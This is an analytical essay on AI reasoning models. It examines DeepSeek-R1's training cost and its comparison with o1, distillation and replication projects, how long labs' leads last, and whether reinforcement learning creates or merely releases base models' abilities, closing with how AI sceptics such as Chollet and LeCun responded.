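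| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but scored lower on tests of factual knowledge and code editing. Leaked test questions probably do not explain the mathematics result. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's training, R1 solved 75 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 80 per cent. On the ECI, R1 was 3 points behind o1. That is about two and a half months of progress at the pace of reasoning models since 2024, or half a year at the earlier pace.

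### What the $294,000 paid for

The *Nature* version puts the cost of R1 at $294,000. This is the price of 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Writing the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The largest omission from the $300,000 figure for reasoning training is the base model. That model cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, or some 20 times as much. The article's subheading nevertheless credits DeepSeek with making the model "for $300,000". The figure also leaves out trial runs on a smaller model, failed experiments, and wages, including those of the people who wrote and checked examples.

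A company that already had a good base model could expect to spend roughly $294,000 on computing to copy the final recipe. The two main runs together used 512 chips for less than 12 days. Ege Erdil's earlier estimate of $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning was too high by a factor of more than three. Josh You's estimate that the reinforcement learning took 20 per cent as much computing as pretraining also looks too high, since the new figures suggest about 5 per cent.

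R1 also benefited from coming later than o1. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a developer 4.3 months behind a rival would need roughly a quarter to a third as much compute to match it. The estimate is very uncertain, and its author's range for the following year is 2- to 200-fold. It also counts only the compute used to train the model itself, which understates the total behind a model that learns from a stronger one's outputs.

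### Copying a model, repeating the training and matching the best

News coverage of cheap reasoning models in early 2025 often treated three different achievements as one: training a model on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation), using reinforcement learning to get a base model to produce long reasoning, and matching the best model in the world, which is the hardest of the three.

Distillation was by far the cheapest approach. For s1, Muennighoff's team collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each. They removed faulty items and questions that either of two ordinary models could solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. At the chip rental rate DeepSeek assumed, that would cost about $14, excluding the base model, the use of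 Gemini and earlier experiments.

The researchers then forced the model to think for longer. When it tried to stop, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its answer and correct a mistake. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, of which Qwen solved 8 before training, 15 afterwards, and 17 with forced thinking. Forcing stopped helping after about six repetitions, and too much of it could send the model into loops.

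Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1 beats o1-preview by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics. This is a relative difference, as s1 scored 56.7 per cent on the AIME and o1-preview scored 44.6 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, s1 was almost 14 points behind o1-preview. The s1 result shows that a good base model needs few examples to start reasoning at length, but those examples came from a model that could already do so.

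Other groups also taught 32-billion-parameter Qwen models from the outputs of stronger ones:

| Student | Teacher | Examples | Teacher's AIME score | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 60.0% | 56.7% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 79.8% | 63.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 79.8% | 72.6% |

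Every student model scored below the teacher model whose outputs it was trained on. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B had the better teacher and scored much higher. Sky-T1, from a group at Berkeley, cost less than $450 to train. It could not have existed without Alibaba's QwQ, so its cost is a poor guide to what Alibaba or OpenAI had spent.

DeepSeek itself made six distilled models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 per cent of AIME problems, three times GPT-4o's share, but scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9 per cent. Distillation could give a very small model mathematical skill without a large model's knowledge.

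For small models, reinforcement learning from a base model took more work than training on R1's outputs and produced weaker results. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME. A model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 per cent. TinyZero, another Berkeley project, repeated the R1-Zero method on a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30. It mainly used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to try combinations and check them, which reproduced the basic effect, but it came nowhere near o1's ability.

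DeepScaleR, from another Berkeley team, combined the two methods by training DeepSeek's smallest distilled model further with reinforcement learning, gradually raising the limit on the length of its answers. About $4,500 of computing raised the model's AIME score to 43.1 per cent, close to o1-preview's. The AI platform Hugging Face started Open-R1 days after R1's release to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not released, so that others could repeat the whole process.

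None of these small projects matched the best models across many subjects. In the first months only large companies came close, and they had strong base models of their own.

### Whether DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models

If R1 was mainly distilled from o1, its release would show how quickly a model can be copied, not how quickly a rival can reproduce the training. Press reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using outputs from their models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It conceded that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, but said it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pretraining.

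Two facts support DeepSeek on the main point. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so rivals could collect its answers but not its full chains of thought. DeepSeek also says its base model's knowledge cutoff was July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. If that date is right, the OpenAI text on those pages came from ordinary chat models.

DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any public reasoning model existed. The trained model solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME and 18.1 per cent of the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9 and 4.6 per cent for Alibaba's chat version. The gain is small compared with R1's, but it cannot have come from o1's outputs.

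Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper and worked on Open-R1, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 was trained without OpenAI's examples, but he thought replications by other groups had shown that the recipe probably worked well enough without them. Another researcher, Huan Sun, found DeepSeek's denial as convincing as a publication could make it.

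DeepSeek has not published the rest of its training data, so some doubt remains about where it came from. The company reused some of V3's general examples to train R1, and its denial about reasoning does not establish the source of those examples. OpenAI's text may therefore have improved the base model or R1's manner in conversation. But it does not explain R1's gains in mathematics well, because R1-Zero had already achieved most of them by trial and error.

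### Why it went so fast

Rivals already had base models as good as GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably used as its base. On the ECI, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 in July 2024 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 129.1 that September, compared with 129.1 for GPT-4o. Anyone could download both. A strong base mattered. Reinforcement learning failed on DeepSeek's first small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, whose answers grew longer and repetitive without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek saw large gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that good mathematical pretraining can partly make up for small size.

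The method was also simple. Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and reported that, like DeepSeek, it had needed neither tree search nor rewards for individual steps. Since the two companies arrived at such similar methods separately, the method was probably not hard to find once they knew roughly where to look.

After OpenAI announced o1, other laboratories knew which approach to pursue. Their managers no longer had to ask, as OpenAI's had, whether it would work before they moved chips and staff to it. DeepSeek then released R1 and published the details that OpenAI had withheld. Sun said in September 2025 that almost all that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

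It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed, because they acted at the same time. DeepSeek released its preview ten weeks after o1-preview, which suggests that some rivals had started work before o1-preview came out. DeepSeek's description of its Qwen2-Math-7B experiment does not make clear whether it ran the experiment before September 2024 or only used a model released before then. If it ran the experiment earlier, it had found a weak form of the effect without OpenAI's help.

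### How long a lead lasts

The last column shows how long each leading model stayed ahead in Epoch AI's scores before another company's model matched or passed it.

| Leading model | Release | First rival to match it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | o1-preview | 2.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
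| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

Reasoning training gave OpenAI a somewhat longer lead than companies had held in mid-2024, but a much shorter one than it had with GPT-4. Small errors in the scores can greatly change the measured leads. The 7.1-month estimate of o3's lead is probably too high, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 2.8 months, well inside the margin of error. A month's lead also represents more progress than it used to. At 14 points a year, models gain about 4 points in 3.4 months, which would have taken eight months at the old rate.

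Models with freely downloadable weights have stayed further behind. The next table lists six that set open-weight records and, for each, the time since any model first reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 |
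| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |

R1 followed o1 unusually closely, partly because OpenAI waited three months after publishing o1's scores before releasing the full model. The lag then grew to more than six months and has shrunk since. These figures measure the lag when an open model is released, which is when it is smallest, because it grows every day until the next open release. The best open model was more than nine months behind just before Kimi K2.5 came out, and almost eight months behind just before Kimi K3.

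The practical lag may be longer than either figure if some open models, like small models trained by imitation, do better on benchmarks than in practical use. The gap also widened in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored almost 9 points higher than Kimi K3.

### What quick replication says about a jump

A discovery can be both large and easy to copy. Nuclear weapons far exceeded the earlier trend in explosive power, yet the Soviet Union tested one only four years after the United States did, with help from espionage. The first developer must search through many ideas without knowing whether any will work. Followers skip most of that search, so R1's low cost is weak evidence about how hard o1 was to invent.

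Rivals' results before they adopted the method are better evidence. In competition mathematics, they had nothing comparable. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, solved 16.0 per cent of AIME problems, while o1-preview solved 44.6 per cent. Other companies' models made similarly large gains once they had reasoning training, as one would expect if the method itself had caused a jump. But on the ECI, which covers a broad range of tests, the same Claude model was only 1.5 points behind o1-preview, so a rival had come almost as far by other means. It was still more than 8 points behind the full o1.

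Christiano, who argues that progress will be smooth, expects many competent groups to be close behind any leader in a valuable field. The short leads give his argument some support, but a sudden discovery that spread quickly could also have produced them. They are more directly relevant to the fear that a jump would give one company lasting power. Reasoning training did not give any company such power, at least among those that already had strong base models and thousands of chips.

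The speed of reproduction is reassuring only if the leading laboratory releases its work. According to Noam Brown, OpenAI had conclusive early results at least 14 months before R1. Rivals needed only a few months to reproduce the method once o1-preview was public, but a company that kept such a method for internal use could stay ahead for longer.

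## Whether the training created ability or released it

Rivals with good base models copied reasoning training quickly, which suggests that much of the ability may already have been in those models. If so, pretraining could have built up the ability smoothly, even though the method for using it arrived suddenly.

Suppose four successive base models solve a hard question on 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3 per cent of attempts. On a benchmark that allows one attempt, all four would almost always fail. With 256 attempts, their chances of at least one success are 23, 54, 92 and almost 100 per cent. If reasoning training then raises the last model's success rate on a single attempt to 60 per cent, users see a jump from 3 to 60 per cent, but anyone tracking results over 256 attempts would have seen the ability grow gradually. This latent-ability argument can reconcile a sharp rise in scores with a continuous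 view of AI progress, but it fails if training lets models solve problems that their base models could not solve even with many attempts.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether the training created new ability by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with versions trained with reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually scored higher after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and visual mathematics showed a similar pattern.

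The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems and on 821 similar ones they had left out of the training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
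| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. In a hypothetical test with two problems, training makes the model much better at problem A but eliminates its rare correct solutions to problem B.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A on one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B on one attempt | 2% | 0% |
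| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@10 | 54% | 50% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at nine attempts. Training can easily cause such a loss, because only 15 per cent of groups of eight attempts at B contain a correct answer. The model therefore gets little reward for B while training adapts it to A.

On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Pass@k can therefore detect new ability, so finding none after reinforcement learning is stronger evidence that the training didn't create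 any.

These results support the view that training released ability, but they are weaker evidence that it destroyed any. The model made most of its pass@1 gain on new problems in the first 150 steps, while its pass@256 on those problems fell by only 0.8 points. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, and pass@256 on the new ones fell by 4.4 points. Much of the narrowing may therefore come from training too long on the same problems. Reinforce++, one of the other five algorithms in the study, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts.

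The training was also small in scale. Its 450 steps, each with 128 problems and eight attempts per problem, come to about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. DeepSeek's early results with small models were poor, so experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model may also miss abilities that training creates in larger ones.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Base models vary their answers more than reasoning models do, so they are likely to benefit more from lucky guesses when k is large.

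Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes to check whether it was valid. Among AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five out of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. For the trained model, the figure was four out of six. On a much easier benchmark, it was 24 out of 25 for the base model and 23 out of 25 for the trained one.

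Even a solution that looks sound can contain lucky errors. Yue and colleagues print one such solution as correct. The problem asks how many residents of a town own four kinds of object. The base model first got a negative number of people, rejected this as impossible and tried again, eventually reaching the right answer of 73. But its final calculation used 1,924 for a sum that is really 2,024 and 805 for one that is really 905, and the two errors cancelled out.

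Correct answers often rest on flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that this was true of 26 per cent of the correct answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as judged by Claude. Reaching an answer with no real reasoning is much rarer in mathematics with open answers, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), although it does happen. Luck probably inflates base models' scores but doesn't fully explain them, because the same pattern appears in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test.

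### Gains from meaningless rewards

If a model improves when its rewards carry no information about which answers are right, the rewards cannot have taught it to reason correctly. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

| Reward given for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
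| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The researchers attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which can strengthen habits the model already has. If the rule limits a token's new probability to 1.2 times the old one, a token that starts at 90 per cent can rise to 100, while one that starts at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2. One such habit was writing code while reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65 to over 90 per cent under meaningless rewards, and that using code was associated with higher accuracy.

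The effect is smaller than it first seemed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that several papers of this kind, including this one, understate how well the model does before training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards* gives the starting score as 64.3 per cent instead of 49.4. If the scores after training stand, correct rewards added about 14 points and random ones about 6.5. Random rewards then produced less than half the gain of correct ones, rather than the nearly three-quarters implied by the lower starting score.

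Memorised test questions may explain part of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each problem's text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8 per cent. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the Qwen model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that only correct rewards brought steady improvement on newly generated calculation problems.

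Random rewards also did little for most other models, or made them worse. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains for Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though Llama almost never used code. Meaningless rewards are therefore good evidence that training can release ability in some models on some tasks, but they do not explain gains on new competition problems, where the reward has to be correct.

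### Better sampling without training

If training only makes a model favour its own best answers, a better way of choosing among them should work as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α, such as 4, and samples in proportion to the result. This makes likely answers much more likely.

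Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, because temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin with A, which leads to one complete answer with an overall probability of 40 per cent, or with B, which leads to three answers at 20 per cent each. An ordinary model begins with B 60 per cent of the time. Applying the fourth power to the first token alone raises that to 84 per cent. Applying it to complete answers instead gives A a weight of 0.4⁴ and B a weight of 3 × 0.2⁴, so the model begins with A 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling therefore tends to avoid openings that are likely overall but lead to no single likely answer.

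Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes some text, goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. A formula based on the probabilities of the two versions determines which to keep, and the process repeats. This method nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and did better in programming, with no training and no checker. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

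Harder problems gave a different result. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with reinforcement learning on two newer base models:

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
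| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling favours text to which the model assigns high probability, so memorised MATH-500 problems may have raised scores in the earlier experiments on Qwen2.5. The AIME results are evidence against the simplest form of the latent-ability argument, in which a model's most probable answers are also its best.

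### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang and colleagues also looked for where the trained model's advantage arises. They let the base model write each answer but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened about 4 per cent of the time. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Just making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

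The base model could therefore do most of the work once something else had made certain choices. Zhang and colleagues cite Gandhi and colleagues (2025) as finding that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and Venhoff and colleagues (2025) as finding that training mainly teaches models when to do so. Timing does seem to matter, because fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the view that training released existing ability. It reports that training changed what models wrote without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors internally.

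But 4 per cent of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens. If the base model had an even chance of choosing each of them, it would choose them all about once in 10^75 attempts. It could also reach a correct answer in other ways, so its chance of success is far higher. Still, a base model's ability in principle to write a solution is weak evidence that anyone could obtain it.

### Problems that the base model never solved

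Some studies find that models solve new problems after reinforcement learning. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, cite *ProRL* (2025) as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model also stopped solving a growing number of others, so a stable or falling average can hide gains. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

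This is the clearest evidence for new ability in mathematics, but failing 256 times does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. Even a model that succeeds 1.2 per cent of the time would fail all 256 about one time in twenty.

Training can also let a model solve new problems by improving skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes such gains to the way errors compound over long chains of reasoning. With 90 per cent accuracy per step, a model completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. At 98 per cent per step, it succeeds 13 per cent of the time. Because the base model could already do each step but would almost never complete the whole solution, whether training created the ability or released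 it is partly a choice of words.

### Agents and long tasks

An agent's later choices depend on what its earlier actions found. Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore varied both the number of attempts and the number of actions allowed in each attempt in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool on 200 questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of search per attempt.

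| Test, 100 questions each | Solved before training | Solved after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded the agent's abilities on questions that need a sequence of searches. The evidence is thin, because a split at least as uneven as five gains to one loss would occur 22 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. Combining the two search tests gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The starting model had also already been through instruction training, so it was not a true base model.

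Zhu and colleagues found larger differences. Their trained agents, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, stayed ahead of the starting models at up to 128 attempts on several tasks, including realistic work at a computer's command line. The advantage depended on having enough turns. The next table gives the smaller model's success rate with eight attempts:

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before training | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before training | All turns, after |
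|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid of ice and holes | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming with test feedback | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Using software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Querying a database | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

The trained agent had mainly become better at recovering from mistakes, and did not generally make better individual moves. In matched situations on the programming task, it made the better choice only 46.8 per cent of the time. After a deliberately introduced error, it did so 67.3 per cent of the time, and it went on to solve the task in 38.5 per cent of cases, compared with 22.9 per cent for the starting model.

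These results suggest that training created ability in a practical sense. Repeated sampling can compensate for a model's weakness on short problems whose answers are easy to check. But if an agent needs an hour per attempt and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a success takes an average of 10,000 hours of computer time, and someone must still recognise it. Some actions, such as changing a live database, also cannot be repeated at will. On long tasks, a small improvement in recovering from errors can therefore turn a theoretical ability into a usable one. Both studies tested small agents, so their results may not apply to leading models.

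### An experiment that could decide

A developer could settle much of this by saving copies of one large model throughout pretraining and giving each copy the same reasoning training, at the scale of R1-Zero or beyond. The test problems would need to be new and have answers that a model cannot guess, such as programs with thorough tests or proofs that a computer can check. Before the reasoning training, each copy would attempt every problem 100,000 times. If all attempts at a problem failed, the copy's true success rate on it would very probably be below 0.003 per cent, a much tighter limit than 256 attempts would give. At 5,000 tokens an attempt and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost about $500 per problem for each copy.

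If trained copies then reliably solved many of the problems that their untrained versions had failed 100,000 times, reasoning training would have created ability in every sense that matters to users. The latent-ability argument would be much stronger if nearly all their successes came from problems that the untrained versions sometimes solved. The series of copies would also test the argument's claim about smoothness. If that claim is right, the success rate before reasoning training should rise gradually from one copy to the next. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests a supplementary test that needs fewer resources: training a model with random rewards and measuring how far its performance rises without any information about correct answers. Comparing that rise across the copies would show whether dormant ability had been building up during pretraining.

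## How sceptics of language models responded

Several sceptics had argued that language models retrieve memorised patterns and cannot really reason. How to judge that claim also depends on whether reasoning training created new ability or released ability the base models already had. If the ability was already there, the sceptics had underestimated the base models. If training created it, they may have been right about base models and wrong only about how hard it would be to train them to reason.

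After reasoning models arrived, some sceptics changed their forecasts or their view of what the systems are. Others narrowed their claims or kept them unchanged. Keeping a claim is reasonable if the new results didn't contradict it.

| Sceptic | Claim before o1 | Did reasoning models contradict it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | Bigger models won't learn to handle new problems, and reasoning is the hard part to add | Only the part about difficulty | Changed his account of the systems |
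| Subbarao Kambhampati | Language models cannot plan | Partly | Narrowed the claim |
| Yann LeCun | Errors pile up as a model writes, so long answers go wrong | Yes, if taken literally | No change in his wider view |
| Gary Marcus | Neural networks need machinery for handling symbols | Unclear | No change |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Scaling alone will not lead to general intelligence | No | No change |
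| Garrison Lovely | The next generation of models will disappoint | Partly | Changed his forecast |

### Chollet's forecast and his answer to o3

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made the most testable claims. He had designed the ARC puzzles so that memorisation would not help. In June 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a prize of more than a million dollars for solving them. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the best language model might score 80 per cent within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out. He added that a high score would mean little if developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. Knoop expected the puzzles to take years to solve.

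Chollet compared a language model to a store of small programs. Given a question, the model fetches a program that fits and runs it. More training adds programs and makes the model more skilled, but on this account it still cannot write a new program for an unfamiliar problem. He wanted a system that would search for a new program each time, with a neural network guiding the search.

Patel said his more optimistic friends expected developers to succeed within a couple of years in using reinforcement learning to encourage chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. This is close to how DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero. Chollet replied that time would tell, but his intuition was that deliberate reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released o1-preview three months later, so the optimists were right about the method, which arrived a little sooner than they expected.

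That August, Chollet told a conference in Seattle that language models could not scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means the ability to master any new skill quickly from little data. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed the models' apparent progress in weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes.

o1-preview gave him little reason to reconsider, since it scored only 18 per cent on the puzzles. The day after its release, ARC Prize described o1 as a shift from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, though it accepted that intermediate steps let a model combine pieces it has learned, and so generalise further.

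o3 did change his mind. Its higher score, 87.5 per cent, passed the mark in Patel's question after only six months. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, but only on hundreds of them, far from the millions Chollet had in mind. In his analysis for ARC Prize, he wrote that language models had lacked the ability to recombine their knowledge into a new program, and that OpenAI's o series "fixes that".

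He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also suggested that it might score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set then being prepared, even with a lot of computing power. The released version of o3 scored 6.5 per cent at its high setting, according to ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model Is Best*. This result fits his forecast, although OpenAI had changed the model since he assessed it and the released version used much less computing power. ARC Prize responded similarly to GPT-6 Astra's leap in September 2026.

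### Whether a reasoning model is still a language model

Chollet responded to o3 by implying that it was a different kind of system, so he had still been right about language models. Some readers thought he was trying to avoid admitting he was wrong.

His reply deserves serious consideration because he had named the missing feature before o1 appeared. In June 2024 he complained that an ordinary model is frozen while it answers and does not adapt to the task. He credited the best ARC results of the time to a team that briefly retrained its model on every puzzle, and said that without this step the score fell to 1 or 2 per cent. Some ordinary models still scored very low after o3. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025, scored 4.4 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, while Grok 3 Mini, a small reasoning model, scored 16.5 per cent at its low setting.

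Chollet was less successful at explaining how o3 worked. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of thought, perhaps in the way AlphaZero searches through moves, with a second model judging its progress. He also thought it relied on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described a month later, needed no such search, second model or labelled examples. It also didn't need a new architecture, although Chollet had written that o3's improvement proved "architecture is everything".

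ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) calls R1-Zero the more important of the two models. It also repeats the claim that scaling up pretraining alone will not lead to AGI, and says that most of the industry still believed otherwise the previous summer.

Whether o3 is a "plain" language model depends on the definition. If the term covers only networks trained to predict text, o3 is not one, but neither was ChatGPT in 2022, because OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback. If it covers any network that writes one token after another, R1 certainly qualifies. Chollet's earlier claims are more useful to examine than the definition. He had said that models would not solve his puzzles by memorising more programs, and the evidence mostly supports him. He had also expected reasoning to be very hard to add, but he was wrong.

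If he is right about pretraining, o3's result on the puzzles was a break from the progress pretraining had been producing. That is stronger evidence of a jump on this test than of a jump in AI as a whole, because the wider trend had always depended on new methods as well as larger models.

### Planning, compounding errors and symbols

Kambhampati, the computer scientist who refereed DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, had argued that language models cannot plan. The title of a 2022 paper from his group says that large language models "still can't plan". The title of a 2024 paper repeats this but asks whether "large reasoning models" can. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 paper as showing that o1 did significantly better than earlier models. By putting o1 in a separate category, Kambhampati's group kept its claim about older models and left the question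 open for newer ones, which made the claim narrower but easier to test.

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, had argued in talks in 2023 that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token is acceptable with probability p, and errors are independent and permanent, an answer of T tokens is free of errors with probability

p^T

On 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote 8,793 tokens on average. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per token, an answer of that length would be free of errors about once in 6,600 attempts, but R1 solved 61.8 per cent of the problems. The per-token calculation fails because a model can notice and correct its mistakes, and reasoning training makes such corrections more common.

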